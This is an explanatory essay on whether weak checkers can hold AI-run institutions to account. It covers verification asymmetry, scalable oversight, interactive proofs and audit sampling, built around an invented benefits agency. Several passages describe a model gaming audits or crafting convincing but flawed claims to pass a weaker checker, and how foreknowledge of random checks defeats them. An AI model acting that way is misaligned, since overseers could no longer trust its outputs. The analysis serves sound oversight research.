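# Can weaker tools check AI-run institutions? Whether checking is easier than producing

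## What is the claim that weaker tools can check AI-run institutions?

An AI-run institution is a government agency, court, bank or similar body in which AI systems make most of the decisions and write the records and reasons for them. People may still head it and sign its letters. How outsiders could hold such a body to account is an open problem in AI governance. One proposed answer is that citizens and regulators don't need AI as capable as the institution's own, because checking a claim takes less capability than producing it. For example, someone who could never solve a hard sudoku can still check whether a finished grid repeats a number in any row.

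Governments are already moving piecemeal towards AI-run institutions. *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, an essay on the website of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, describes American human-services programmes that have long relied on both staff and machines, and private health insurers that widely use algorithms to review, approve and deny coverage. These are still human institutions with automated parts, whereas the argument about weaker checkers concerns institutions that have become mostly automated.

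### Why people worry about losing influence

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the worry "gradual disempowerment", in contrast to the sudden AI takeover that much of the safety literature discusses. They distinguish people's explicit control over the large systems they live under, such as voting and consumer choice, from the influence people have because economies and states have needed them to function. A state that depends on its citizens as taxpayers, workers and soldiers has a reason beyond elections to look after them. As AI replaces human labour and thought, that dependence shrinks, and the explicit controls may weaken too.

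A benefits office is a small-scale example of how this could happen. Some of its human staff can refuse an unlawful instruction, leak it or complain about it. If models replace the staff, those people are gone, even if the law stays the same. Outsiders then have to learn from the office's own outputs what a clerk might once have told them.

Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-run bureaucracy to become harder for people to follow, and they warn that reviewing it may take more AI. If the reviewing AI has to be as capable as the AI it reviews, only those who can afford the best models can do the reviewing, and someone must then oversee the reviewing AI. If a much weaker tool is enough, a claimants' association could run it. The remedies Kulveit and colleagues suggest include making AI outputs easier to understand and giving people AI delegates to act for them.

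*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenario and related accounts, which all assume uninterrupted technological progress. The checking problem would remain even if progress stopped, since an agency can hand over its paperwork to models that never improve again. The problem can also arise when an institution behaves well. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (2026) describes a "verifiability gap" in which a firm's system stays accurate but the firm can no longer substantiate what the system did.

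### A benefits agency and its four claims

Take an invented benefits agency that decides 1,000,000 cases a year. Its models read the applications, gather the records, set the payments, write the letters and draft the replies to complaints. The agency makes four claims:

- This payment follows the statutory formula.
- Fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong.
- No hidden rule disadvantages a group.
- This policy serves claimants best.

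The agency is the producer, the party that makes a claim and wants others to accept it. The checker is the person, body or tool that decides whether to accept it, such as a claimant, an auditor, a court, or a journalist with a small model on a laptop. The capability gap is how much better the producer is than the checker at a particular task, so it can differ from task to task. The agency's model may be far better than a claimant at legal drafting, while the two are equally good at adding up a column of figures.

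A checker can make two kinds of error. It can accept a false claim (a false acceptance) or reject a true one (a false rejection). Suppose 10,000 of the agency's million payments break the formula, and a checking tool passes one in ten of the bad payments and flags one in 200 of the good ones. The tool then produces 1,000 false acceptances and 4,950 false rejections. More than a third of the 13,950 payments it flags are correct. The false acceptances leave families short of money, while the false rejections do harm more slowly, as people learn to ignore the tool.

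The same two terms apply to claims about the whole agency. If the true error rate is 3% and an auditor accepts the claim of "fewer than 1%", the auditor has made one false acceptance, even though the agency made 30,000 wrong decisions.

What often makes a claim quick to check is a certificate, which is extra material that the producer supplies along with the claim. For a payment, it could be a worksheet showing the claimant's income and household size, the clause of the statute that applies, and each step of the sum. With the worksheet the checker needs only the statute and arithmetic. Without it the checker must rebuild the case from nothing. (The worksheet does not show that the recorded income is the claimant's real income. For that the checker needs evidence from somewhere other than the agency.)

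*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes an unreleased OpenAI model that solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and supplied machine-checkable proofs. Experts had failed to solve those problems, yet anyone can download the proofs and verify them in minutes.

The agency's other claims come with no such easy check. An auditor can test the error rate on a sample of cases, but someone still has to decide which of the sampled decisions are wrong. That is easy if "wrong" means a slip in the formula, but may take a doctor if it means a misjudged disability. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that there are no hidden rules anywhere in the system, but a thousand clean files would not prove it. To check the claim that the policy serves claimants best, an auditor would have to compare it with policies that nobody has tried, and would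 first need some agreement on what "best" means.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument for weaker checkers needs all of the following:

1. Outsiders can make the institution state claims.
2. For each claim there is a check that takes less capability than producing the claim.
3. The checks cover what people care about.
4. The checks hold against a producer that is trying to pass them.
5. Someone runs the checks, and a failed check has consequences.

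If all five hold, the capability needed to check the institution does not depend on the institution's own capability as a producer, *P*. Each check takes some level of capability, *k*₁, *k*₂, *k*₃ and so on, and a checker whose capability is at least the largest of these can run every check. The agency could therefore switch to a far better model, and the claimants' association could still check its work on the same laptop.

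This works only if the *k*'s stay fixed as *P* grows, which premise 4 ensures. If a better producer can write false claims that pass a check that caught its predecessor, then *k* depends on *P*, and the checker has to keep improving too. Premise 2 is also too weak by itself, because a check that takes 95% of the capability of producing would satisfy it but do citizens very little good. The hopeful conclusion needs checks that are much easier than producing and that remain so as institutions take on harder work.

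*Apodex 1.1* (2026), an engineering paper in which a developer describes its system of cooperating AI agents, makes the case for premise 2 plainly. Each verifier in the system receives one specific claim, the evidence for it and the constraint that the answer must meet. The developer does not have verifiers redo the whole task because a verifier of similar capability can simply add a second chain of errors to the first. The paper summarizes this as "The asymmetry is in the task, not necessarily in model size." This is a developer's rationale for its own design more than a finding. The rationale is sensible, but it also points to a limit of this kind of checking, since a verifier that receives a claim can look for a missing citation but has a much harder time noticing a consideration that nobody wrote down.

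Premise 3 concerns the specification gap, which is the difference between the statement someone checked and what people wanted to know. For example, all 1,000,000 payments might follow the formula while the agency's application form drives away 50,000 people who qualify. Those people never became cases, so no payment claim covers them, and even a perfect check of every payment would miss them.

Premise 1 can fail for legal reasons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Transparency's AI Problem* notes that governments often buy automated decision systems in secret or with limited public oversight, and that American open-records laws do not directly apply to the companies that sell them. A claimant might then be entitled to see the agency's letter but none of the evidence behind it. The premise can also fail because the institution kept no adequate evidence to hand over. *Governing Agentic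 AI in FinTech* concludes from this that a firm's capacity to verify should limit how much authority it gives to AI. Under this rule, a bank should let an AI system price and approve commercial loans by itself only where the bank can keep enough evidence to justify the decisions afterwards.

Trying to pass a check, in the sense of premise 4, does not require malice. If the agency's managers reward a model for clean audits, the model may learn to take the most care with the kinds of files that auditors select, which would improve the audit results without necessarily improving the service.

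At a panel covered in Broadband Breakfast's *A Looming 'Tokenocracy' Threatens Regulators Ability to Govern AI* (2026), the law scholar Kevin Frazier said that only those with tokens (the units of text that AI models process) and access to specialised chips can do the research that holds AI laboratories to account. He was talking about evaluating frontier models, which is much more demanding than re-adding a payment. Still, running even an easy check on a million cases costs money, and premise 5 includes paying for it. The FinTech paper, citing earlier research, argues that people also get worse at verifying when a highly autonomous system runs without real human review.

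Each premise can hold for one of the agency's claims and fail for another. All five look attainable for the claim "this payment follows the statutory formula" if there is a worksheet, a right to see it, and an appeals office that acts on errors. For the claim "this policy serves claimants best", premise 2 is already in doubt.

### Who makes the argument

The argument comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Researchers there, such as Jan Leike, have used it to explain how people could supervise models that outperform them. Researchers call the wider project scalable oversight, and its proposals include debate, in which two AIs argue before a weaker judge. *Civilizational Metamaterials* (2026) observes that such proposals typically assume one overseer (the principal) and one AI (the agent). A developer in that position can retrain a model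 that fails a check. But a million claimants, a legislature, a ministry and the courts all want different things from the benefits agency, and hardly any of them can change the model.

Lawyers and computer scientists made part of the case for public checking before the current generation of AI. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) started from the fact that computers already counted votes, approved loans, picked taxpayers for audit and granted or denied visas. In a talk with the same title, Kroll said that real review of such decisions happens rarely, if at all. He proposed that the systems produce cryptographic evidence of how they reached each decision. Courts and legislatures could use this evidence, and it could also help the people affected trust the process. In a post reproduced in the P2P Foundation's *Accountable Algorithms*, his co-author Ed Felten distinguished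 transparency, which means that the public knows what the algorithm is, from accountable execution, which means that the public can check that it ran correctly in a particular case.

Felten's second idea is almost the same as the agency's first claim. It works well for a statutory formula, because someone can write the formula down and compare the result with it. But if the "algorithm" is a large model's judgement of how disabled someone is, proof that the model ran correctly doesn't show whether the judgement was good.

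Taylor, who helped set up the American government's AI testing body, makes the closest recent argument in public policy. He wants that body to publish its tests and results so that outsiders can check the work, and he wants federal agencies to buy only systems that come with evidence of which constraints were checked, how, and with what uncertainty. That would secure premise 1 through purchasing contracts, without a new disclosure law. He writes that verification works in mathematics but lags behind in engineering, biotechnology and defence, so he does not think the checks are ready. Taylor now runs a company that develops AI with trustworthy outputs, which gives him a commercial interest in the remedy. He uses "verification asymmetry" to mean the growing gap between what AI can do and what people can check, whereas *Apodex 1.1* uses it for the reassuring idea that checking is the narrower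 task.

Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suggested another version, as CryptoSlate reported in *Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin calls 'AI governance' a "bad idea"*. He proposed an open market of AI models for governance decisions, in which anyone could trigger a spot-check of a model and a human jury would judge the result. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation employee, explains a related scheme using the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade but manages only 100. Both schemes save human effort by having people judge a fraction of the cases. They do not make each judgement easier, so the jury must still be able to recognise a bad answer.

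Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues for nearly the opposite conclusion. He writes that theories of government implicitly assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Citizens must be able to follow the justifications they receive, or at least judge an authority by its track record. Rost tests this assumption on six requirements, including accountability, the ability to correct or shut down the authority, and freedom from arbitrary power. Existing expert bodies such as central banks have a limited cognitive advantage over the public, and he finds that the checks on them still work independently of one another. For a hypothetical superintelligent authority, he finds structural failures on four of the six requirements, though he thinks better institutional design could repair two of those. The checks also start to fail together, because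 they all depend on the same capacity for oversight.

Rost and the defenders of weak checkers disagree about what that capacity is. Rost treats it as something close to general ability, which must stay in some proportion to the ability of whoever governs. Under the five premises, it is the ability to do particular tasks whose difficulty stays fixed. The second view seems right for the payment formula, since a checker can recompute a sum without being as able as whoever governs. Rost's view is more persuasive for the claim about the best policy, because a citizen might not understand the reasons offered or be able to tell whether the results were good. Rost is also writing about superintelligence, a far more extreme case than a benefits agency, and he grants that weaker supervisors can partially oversee stronger models.

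## Is checking easier than producing in general?

The second premise, that every claim has a check that takes less capability than producing the claim, usually rests on the principle that evaluation is easier than generation. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team until 2024, stated it in those words in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022). He called it a very general principle that holds across many domains, including alignment research, and gave it as one of five reasons to be hopeful about OpenAI's plan, which involved having AI do some of that research.

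### Leike's case

Leike gave examples of checking being easier than producing in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023). Spectators can tell who is winning a match without being able to play at that level, and a shopper can tell which smartphone she prefers without being able to build one. The example closest to an auditor's work is the bug report. Finding a bug in a large codebase is slow, but a programmer who is told that a certain input makes a certain line misbehave can check the report by running that input.

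Mathematics has even clearer cases. Cook (2024) points out in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that courses on differential equations teach techniques that look like guesswork. A student can still justify the answer by putting it back into the equation. For example, differentiating *y* = e^(−*t*²) gives −2*t*·e^(−*t*²), which is −2*ty*, so *y* solves the equation *y*′ = −2*ty*. The check takes one line, however the solver found the answer.

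In each of these cases, the checker starts with something that makes the check easy. Sport has rules that define winning, the shopper is the authority on her own preferences, someone has already located the bug, and the equation defines exactly what counts as a solution. An outsider checking a benefits agency may have none of these advantages.

Leike conceded some exceptions. Encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a signature is yours. (Someone in the audience pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since anyone can verify one but only the holder of a secret key can make it.) He thought the important question was whether the principle holds for the tasks people care about, which for him meant research. He argued that if good alignment ideas were as hard to evaluate as to come up with, whoever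 had one could not convince anybody else, and the field would have to wait until everyone had the same idea independently.

That is a fair argument about colleagues, but it shows much less about weak checkers, because a colleague who evaluates a research idea has roughly the same training as the person who had it. Colleagues also mostly make honest mistakes, and they rarely pick an idea because its flaws are hard to see.

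Leike expected people to need help checking some tasks, and he sorted tasks into levels. People can reliably evaluate level-one tasks by themselves. For level two they need an AI assistant trained only on level-one tasks, and for level three they need one trained on level-two tasks. He admitted that it is hard to know which level a task is on, and so when to trust the assistant. He also guessed that people do a worse job at higher levels. His example was economic policy, where he wasn't sure that anyone has a good system for finding out what works. The objection he expected most was that an AI has an incentive to write proposals that look good to reviewers but have a fundamental flaw. *Can we safely automate alignment research*, a later essay that takes up his plan, begins its survey of possible failures with evaluation problems that arise even when the AI isn't working against people.

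### What P and NP do and don't establish

Leike also appealed to the classes P and NP from computer science, which Sudoku can explain. The usual grid is 9×9, but the same rules work on larger grids, such as 16×16 or 100×100. The question is whether someone can complete a partly filled *n*×*n* grid so that no row, column or box repeats a number.

To check a finished *n*×*n* Sudoku grid, you look at each cell three times, once each for its row, column and box, and check that the clues are unchanged. That takes about 3*n*² looks, or 243 for a 9×9 grid and 30,000 for a 100×100 grid. Finding the solution by brute force can take far more work, because a 9×9 grid with 51 empty cells has 9⁵¹ possible fillings, about 5 × 10⁴⁸. Good programs rule out nearly all of them and solve newspaper puzzles almost at once, but no known method stays fast on every grid as *n* grows.

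A problem is in P if some program can always solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check that quickly. More exactly, there must be a fast checking program *V* such that, for every input *x*:

the answer for *x* is "yes" ⇔ there is a short certificate *w* for which *V*(*x*, *w*) accepts

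In sudoku, *x* is the grid of clues and *w* is the finished grid. Every problem in P is also in NP, because the checker can ignore the certificate and solve the problem itself. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that there are problems in NP that no fast algorithm can solve.

NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are quick to check. If the conjecture is true, some of these problems are slow to solve. People often take the conjecture as mathematical support for Leike's principle, but we can't infer from it how many of the claims that an agency or a bank makes are quick to check.

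The definition is also lopsided. A finished grid proves that a solution exists. Proving that none exists means ruling out every possible filling, and no known kind of certificate for this is always short.

### Programs that halt, and goods with hidden flaws

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the point about NP and added an example in which producing is easier than checking. A program halts if it eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing a program that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do. But no procedure can decide for every program whether it halts.

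Scientific American has published a short proof that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it halts. Suppose such a procedure *H* existed. Write a program *Q*, *N* bits long, that contains *H*. *Q* uses *H* to find all the programs up to 100*N* bits long that halt, runs them, and prints the smallest positive whole number that none of them printed. But *Q* is only *N* bits long, so it is one of those programs, and it prints a number that none of them prints. This is a contradiction, so *H* cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends this result to every non-trivial question about what a program does. The newsletter Computer Things notes that this rules out perfect bug finders, though the task can become possible for particular kinds of programs and inputs.

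The comparison in Wentworth's example is a bit unfair. The producer gets to choose one easy program, while the checker has to handle any program anyone might write. Checking only the line that prints "hello" would be trivial too. Still, an outsider often has to check whatever turns up, so the mismatch is realistic.

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, claimed that if he researched any object in his house in depth, such as the keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, a chair and screen might hold his neck at a slightly wrong angle, and he would only notice hours later that it was sore. Because buyers don't notice such flaws in the shop, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

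In the discussion below the essay, he gave harder cases. Suppose he hires a contractor to write part of an app and receives a large chunk of C code. He would have to find out whether it does what he wants and whether it has security holes. Tools can prove such things about code, but he'd first have to write down what he wants in a formal language, which he thinks is at least as much work as writing the code. In another case, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product that fails if any single part is bad. Even after the product fails, a worker can't tell whether his own part was fine without a large investigation.

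Wentworth's example of household goods is an impression, with no count of flawed products. He says his view is testable but that testing it would be very costly. One commenter reported the opposite experience, saying that his research into popular products mostly turned up clever features he hadn't known about. The example of the contractor's code is better evidence, since anyone who has commissioned software will recognise the problem.

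Wentworth also argued that most real problems are outside NP, giving the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best for him by his own long-term values. Another commenter pointed out that this isn't a computational problem at all until someone says what "best" means. If Wentworth could write down a formula that scored each refrigerator, a computer could pick the winner immediately. So the difficulty here is the specification gap, which a faster computer wouldn't close.

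### Sending it back

Wentworth was disputing alignment researcher Paul Christiano's optimism about delegating work. Christiano replied that a checker doesn't have to settle every case. Suppose you ask for a pile of sand more than 6 inches tall and someone brings one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. Measuring it would take very precise instruments and some agreement about what "tall" means for a heap of sand, but you could just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, if you ask for a program that halts and receive one that halts only if it finds a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic, you can ask for a different one.

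This is a strong reply, and the method is common. Many websites don't let visitors post raw HTML, the code behind web pages, because it is hard to be sure it is harmless. They offer a simpler formatting language in which visitors can't write most of the dangerous things. The sites lose some flexibility, but they can check the text.

A checker who sends back everything unclear will also send back good work. That may matter little to someone commissioning research from an AI, because the AI can produce another proposal. It matters much more when a disabled person's payment is under review. The checker also needs the power to refuse. A ministry buying a decision system can reject one it can't follow, but if a claimant rejects an agency's explanation, the agency's decision still stands.

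Christiano's other reply was that checking can be difficult and still be easier than producing. In one exchange, he distinguished "recognition is not trivial" from "recognition is as hard as generation". Someone who shares his view applied this to the household goods, saying that hidden flaws in a refrigerator hardly matter to the argument unless building a better refrigerator would be easier than noticing the flaws.

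That works as a defence of delegation. A company deciding whether to use an AI model for a task needs to know only that supervising the model is less trouble than doing the task itself. The distinction between "easier than producing" and "easy" protects Christiano's argument from Wentworth's refrigerator example, but it counts against a citizens' group with a laptop, which needs the stronger claim that checking is easy. Christiano's side doesn't have to defend that claim.

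### When the producer looks for gaps

Wentworth replied that the difficulty comes mainly from adversaries. A checker can send back a pile of sand that is visibly borderline. But an adversary looks for a case where the checker feels sure and is wrong, so the checker sees no reason to send it back.

Anyone under evaluation can be an adversary in this sense. *Towards a Science of AI Evaluations*, an essay on the University of Oxford's computer science site, points out that those being evaluated commonly have a strong incentive to make the measurement come out in their favour. Any process that keeps whatever passes a check and discards the rest will tend to find the gaps in the check.

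In a discussion of AI-written research proposals, one participant supposed that 2²⁰⁰ possible proposals would look promising to a human reviewer and that 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. A producer that picked at random among the promising ones would be right with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which is practically never. Christiano objected that the same argument would apply to human researchers, and he thought its conclusion only partly true of them. The count leaves out how the producer searches. A producer trying to be right finds correct proposals far more often than chance, while one trying only to be convincing does not. But then the check is reliable only if the producer is trying to be right, and outsiders wanted a check so that they wouldn't have to assume that.

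Christiano's best answer was that a checker can have help finding problems. He agreed that it is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but said that in practice it is quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one. He asked for an example of a hole that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out. Wentworth answered that people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common, so seeing none is weak evidence that there are none. He suggested looking at a contest for obfuscated C programs. Christiano replied that researchers can at least look for problems across a range of difficulty, such as those that take one, ten or a hundred hours to notice. He added that if someone finds a hole and nobody can follow their reasoning, they can prove it exists by breaking in. He had already looked at some results from a contest for C programs with deliberately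 hidden misbehaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out.

Leike's principle that checking is easier than producing has exceptions, and neither P ≠ NP nor everyday experience makes it a law. The halting example refutes the universal version, though only by giving the checker a much bigger job than the producer. A narrower, still useful claim survives, which is that a checker who can demand evidence, and refuse whatever it can't follow, can often accept good work that it could not have done. Wentworth's point about adversaries limits even this to checks that a false claim can't pass by looking convincing, which includes re-adding a sum but not reading a persuasive report. Christiano himself thought that fooling the reviewer is obviously easier than doing good work in a short review, but that this changes rapidly in long reviews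 with similarly informed critics. To benefit from long reviews, a citizens' group would have to find such critics.

### One example or every case

The form of the claim explains most of this disagreement. A producer can prove that something exists, such as a finished grid or an input that crashes the program, by showing it. If the claim is that there is no flaw anywhere, one example can refute it but never prove it.

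One example can settle each of Leike's favourite cases, including the bug report. Wentworth's contractor has to show that his code has no security holes, which is a claim about every input an attacker might send. This difference also explains why a helper that finds bugs doesn't fully solve the problem. Each time the helper reports a bug and the programmer fixes it, the step is easy to check. But when the reports stop, either the code is clean or the helper can't find the remaining bugs, and the programmer can't tell which from the lack of reports alone.

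A claim about every case is easy to check if the cases can be listed and each takes only a moment. For example, checking that no row in a nine-row grid repeats a number means looking at nine rows. Checking becomes hard when the possible cases vastly outnumber the checks that anyone could run, or when nobody can list them. Sometimes a producer can solve this with a general argument that covers every case. A program with no loops and no calls to itself must halt on every input, and a reader can see that from the text without running it. At best, a checker can get work simple enough for such an argument to exist by sending back work that isn't.

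### Preparing the check

AI researcher Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025) sorts tasks by how the work of checking a solution compares with the work of producing one.

| Checking compared with solving | Wei's examples |
|---|---|
| Much easier | Sudoku; seeing whether a website like Instagram works; confirming an answer that took a search through hundreds of web pages |
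| About the same | Adding two 900-digit numbers; following someone else's data-processing code |
| Harder | Fact-checking every statement in an essay; testing whether a new diet is healthy |

One product can fall into different rows depending on what someone claims about it. The website belongs in the top row only for claims a layperson can check quickly, such as that photos load and messages arrive. Checking whether it leaks those messages runs into Wentworth's contractor problem again.

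The diet is hard to check for a different reason. Anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this benefits the general population would take years. Even the most intelligent checker would have to wait for evidence, though it might design a shorter trial.

Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by doing work beforehand. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition math problem. A good set of test cases lets a programming site judge submitted code without anyone reading it. For other tasks, preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch football player, a list of famous players will confirm many answers, but someone still has to look up the obscure ones.

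Somebody competent has to do the preparation, which can take more effort than the work it later makes easy to check. In the debate over Leike's plan, one sceptic asked, as a guess, whether designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, may have taken about a tenth of the effort that people had already spent learning which attacks a good design must resist. Weak checkers often rely in this way on a stronger one who did the hard part earlier. This helps the argument about citizens, as long as the stronger party was independent of the producer and the preparation doesn't go out of date.

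Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, because training needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Leike's recent experience at Anthropic fits this. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he reports progress in areas of alignment research where his field has found a way to measure results, but little progress on what he calls "hard fuzzy tasks", despite a good part of a year's work on supervising them. He thinks research taste may be one of the things nobody can evaluate reliably, though he expects to work around this by letting models try many things and replicate the interesting results. This is much more cautious than his 2022 claim. His experience also suggests that AI-run institutions will improve fastest at the work outsiders can already check.

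### The agency's four claims

Checking a single payment is like Wei's long addition, because the checker redoes the sum. Checking is hardly any easier than producing here, but that doesn't matter, because the sum is easy for both the checker and the producer. The claim "Every payment follows the formula" covers a list of 1,000,000 cases, and a laptop could check them all if the worksheets were machine-readable. This is the clearest example of a claim that a much weaker checker can handle, and the check doesn't depend on Leike's principle.

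"Fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong" is a claim about a proportion, so a few bad decisions don't refute it, and an auditor can check it without showing that every decision is right. In a random sample of 1,000 decisions, the auditor would expect about 10 wrong ones if the true rate were 1% and about 30 if it were 3%. Cook describes consulting work of this kind, estimating whether a language model's error rate is acceptable. An independent panel of doctors could write an answer key for the disability cases in the sample, and comparing the agency's decisions with the key would then be clerical work. The agency must not learn beforehand which cases are in the sample.

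The claim that no hidden rule disadvantages a group is the hardest kind to check. An application with 40 yes-or-no questions can be filled in 2⁴⁰ ways, about 1.1 trillion. At a million applications a year, the agency would need more than a million years to receive each version once, and a hidden rule might depend on one rare combination of answers. A journalist could refute the claim with two files that differ only in the applicant's ethnicity but got different decisions. Pairs that got the same decision would not prove the claim, and theorems about how well a producer can conceal a flaw add to the difficulty. Christiano's option is the most promising here. A legislature could require the agency to decide by a published table of rules instead of a model that nobody can read. The checker could then read the table for forbidden rules and recompute decisions from it. However, a short table may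 judge disability worse than the model does.

The claim "This policy serves claimants best" is hard to check for nearly all of these reasons. The alternatives are untried, the meaning of "best" is unsettled, and, as with the diet, the effects take years to appear. The agency could instead make a narrower claim, for example that the new policy cut the average wait for a first payment from 40 days to 25. An outsider with the application dates and bank records could check that in an afternoon, but would still not know whether the people who got their money sooner were the ones who needed it most.

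## How can a few random questions test a much stronger party?

Wentworth's adversary looks for a false claim that the checker feels sure about. One defence is to ask questions that the producer can't predict. In an interactive proof, a weak checker questions a strong producer and chooses at least some of the questions at random. The probability that the checker accepts a false claim is small and known, and it stays the same however clever the producer is, so premise 4 holds where such a procedure exists.

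### Checking a product without redoing it

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a very simple check of this kind, which tests whether someone has multiplied two matrices (grids of numbers) correctly. To multiply *A* by *B*, you match each row of *A* with each column of *B*, multiply the paired numbers and add up the results. If *A* has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the top-left entry of the product is 1×5 + 2×7 = 19, and the full product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a producer claims that the product is *C*, with the rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the last entry is wrong.

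The checker tosses two coins to get a list *t* of 0s and 1s. Multiplying a matrix by *t* adds up the columns that *t* marks with a 1. The checker works out *Bt*, multiplies *A* by the result, and compares the answer with *Ct*. If *C* is the true product, the two always agree.

| Random list *t* | *A*(*Bt*) | *Ct* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
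| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Error found |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Error found |

Two of the four equally likely lists expose the error. For any wrong product of any size, at least half of the lists do. If every coin is fixed except the one for a wrong entry's column, switching that coin between 0 and 1 changes the difference between *A*(*Bt*) and *Ct*, so the difference can't be zero both times. A wrong product has less than one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds with fresh coins.

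The check saves no work on 2×2 matrices. For two 1,000×1,000 matrices, the schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the check takes at most 3 million and twenty rounds at most 60 million. A more capable producer is no more likely to get a wrong answer past the check, because the one-half limit on its chance in each round comes from arithmetic.

But the producer has to hand over *C* before the coins land. If it knew the list would be (1, 1), it could submit a wrong product with the rows (20, 21) and (43, 50), which would give (41, 93) and pass.

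### What IP = PSPACE means for a weak checker

A checker with enough time could multiply the matrices itself, but interactive proofs can also settle claims that the checker could never work out alone, such as the claim that a large sudoku has no solution. Nobody knows how to write a short certificate for every claim of this kind, so the checker questions the stronger party instead.

The method turns the claim into a statement about a sum. For example, a producer claims that the values of *x* + 2*xy* add up to 5 over the four ways of setting *x* and *y* to 0 or 1. They actually add up to 4.

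1. The checker asks for the total over *y* as a formula in *x*. The true formula is 4*x*, but its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4. The producer needs 5, so it sends 5*x*.
2. The checker picks a random whole number from 0 to 100 for *x*, say 7. The producer's formula gives 35, while the true one gives 28.
3. The checker asks for the formula in *y* when *x* = 7. The true formula is 7 + 14*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 28. The producer needs 35, so it sends 7 + 21*y*.
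4. The checker picks a random number for *y*, say 3. The producer's formula gives 70. The checker puts *x* = 7 and *y* = 3 into the original expression, gets 49, and rejects the claim.

After one false answer, the producer must keep giving false answers until the last one, which the checker can test without help, unless a random number happens to fall where the producer's false formula agrees with the true one. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so the chance of this is at most 1 in 101 per round. Curves can cross more often than lines, so real protocols draw from a much larger range of numbers. With 100 variables, the sum would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the check would take only 100 rounds. For a sudoku, the expression is zero for every filling that breaks a rule and positive for every other filling, so the sum is zero exactly when there is no solution.

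IP is the class of problems for which a fast checker can confirm a "yes" in such a conversation. PSPACE is the class of problems that a program can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, however long it takes. It includes everything in NP, the claims that no solution exists, and questions such as whether the first player can force a win from a given position in the board game Hex. According to the timeline in *Lecture Notes 22*, from a Boston University course, Adi Shamir showed on 26 December 1989 that the two classes are the same. Thirteen days earlier, Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan had found interactive proofs for a large part of PSPACE. Results from 1987 in the same timeline had suggested that interaction might add little to written proofs.

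IP = PSPACE means that a weak checker can safely check a producer with vastly more computing power. Someone who plays Hex badly could learn with near certainty who wins from a position by questioning a much stronger player. However, the theorem allows the producer unlimited computing power, and answering the questions may take longer than any real machine could run.

Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's *Delegating Computation* (2008) dealt with this by considering only computations that a real machine can finish. The producer does the computation and proves the result with a feasible amount of extra work, and the checker's time is nearly proportional to the size of the input. The main theorem covers computations laid out as circuits, which are networks of simple steps (Jin 2024, lecture slides). The checker's work grows with the longest chain of steps that must be done one after another, but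 hardly at all with the total number of steps.

This method helps more with heavy computations than with benefit payments. A checker still has to read the input, and recomputing a payment from a simple formula takes hardly longer than reading the file. The saving would matter if the agency claimed that a weeks-long simulation had predicted a certain cost for a new policy. The checker could then confirm that the agency had run the simulation as written, but not that the simulation represents the country accurately.

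These proofs also need a computation that is fully written down, which limits their use for the agency's disability decisions. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, study computations that stop along the way to consult something outside, such as a person's judgement or a database. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan had shown that no interactive proof can cover all such computations. If the result depends on every outside answer, the checker has to verify every one. Chen and colleagues avoid this for results that stay the same when a small share ε of the answers is wrong. The checker then needs to verify a number of answers that grows roughly as 1/ε. A regional average of disability scores could tolerate such errors, but an award that depends on one doctor's opinion could not, so someone has to examine that opinion directly.

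### What a clean sample rules out

Most audits use a much simpler random question, which is to ask for the file of a decision drawn by lot. If at least 1% of the agency's decisions are wrong, each draw misses the wrong ones with probability at most 0.99. The chance that 299 draws all miss is at most

0.99²⁹⁹ ≈ 0.0495.

If an auditor draws 299 decisions at random and finds no errors, the auditor can rule out an error rate of 1% or more with 95% confidence. A small organisation can audit a large one this way because the same 299 decisions are enough whether the agency has made ten thousand or a billion.

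A rule that allows no errors will often fail an honest agency, though. If the true error rate is 0.5%, the claim of "fewer than 1%" is true, but a sample of 299 will contain at least one error about 78% of the time. To tell 0.5% from 1% with a 5% chance of a mistake either way, the auditor needs to sample about 3,000 decisions and allow a couple of dozen errors.

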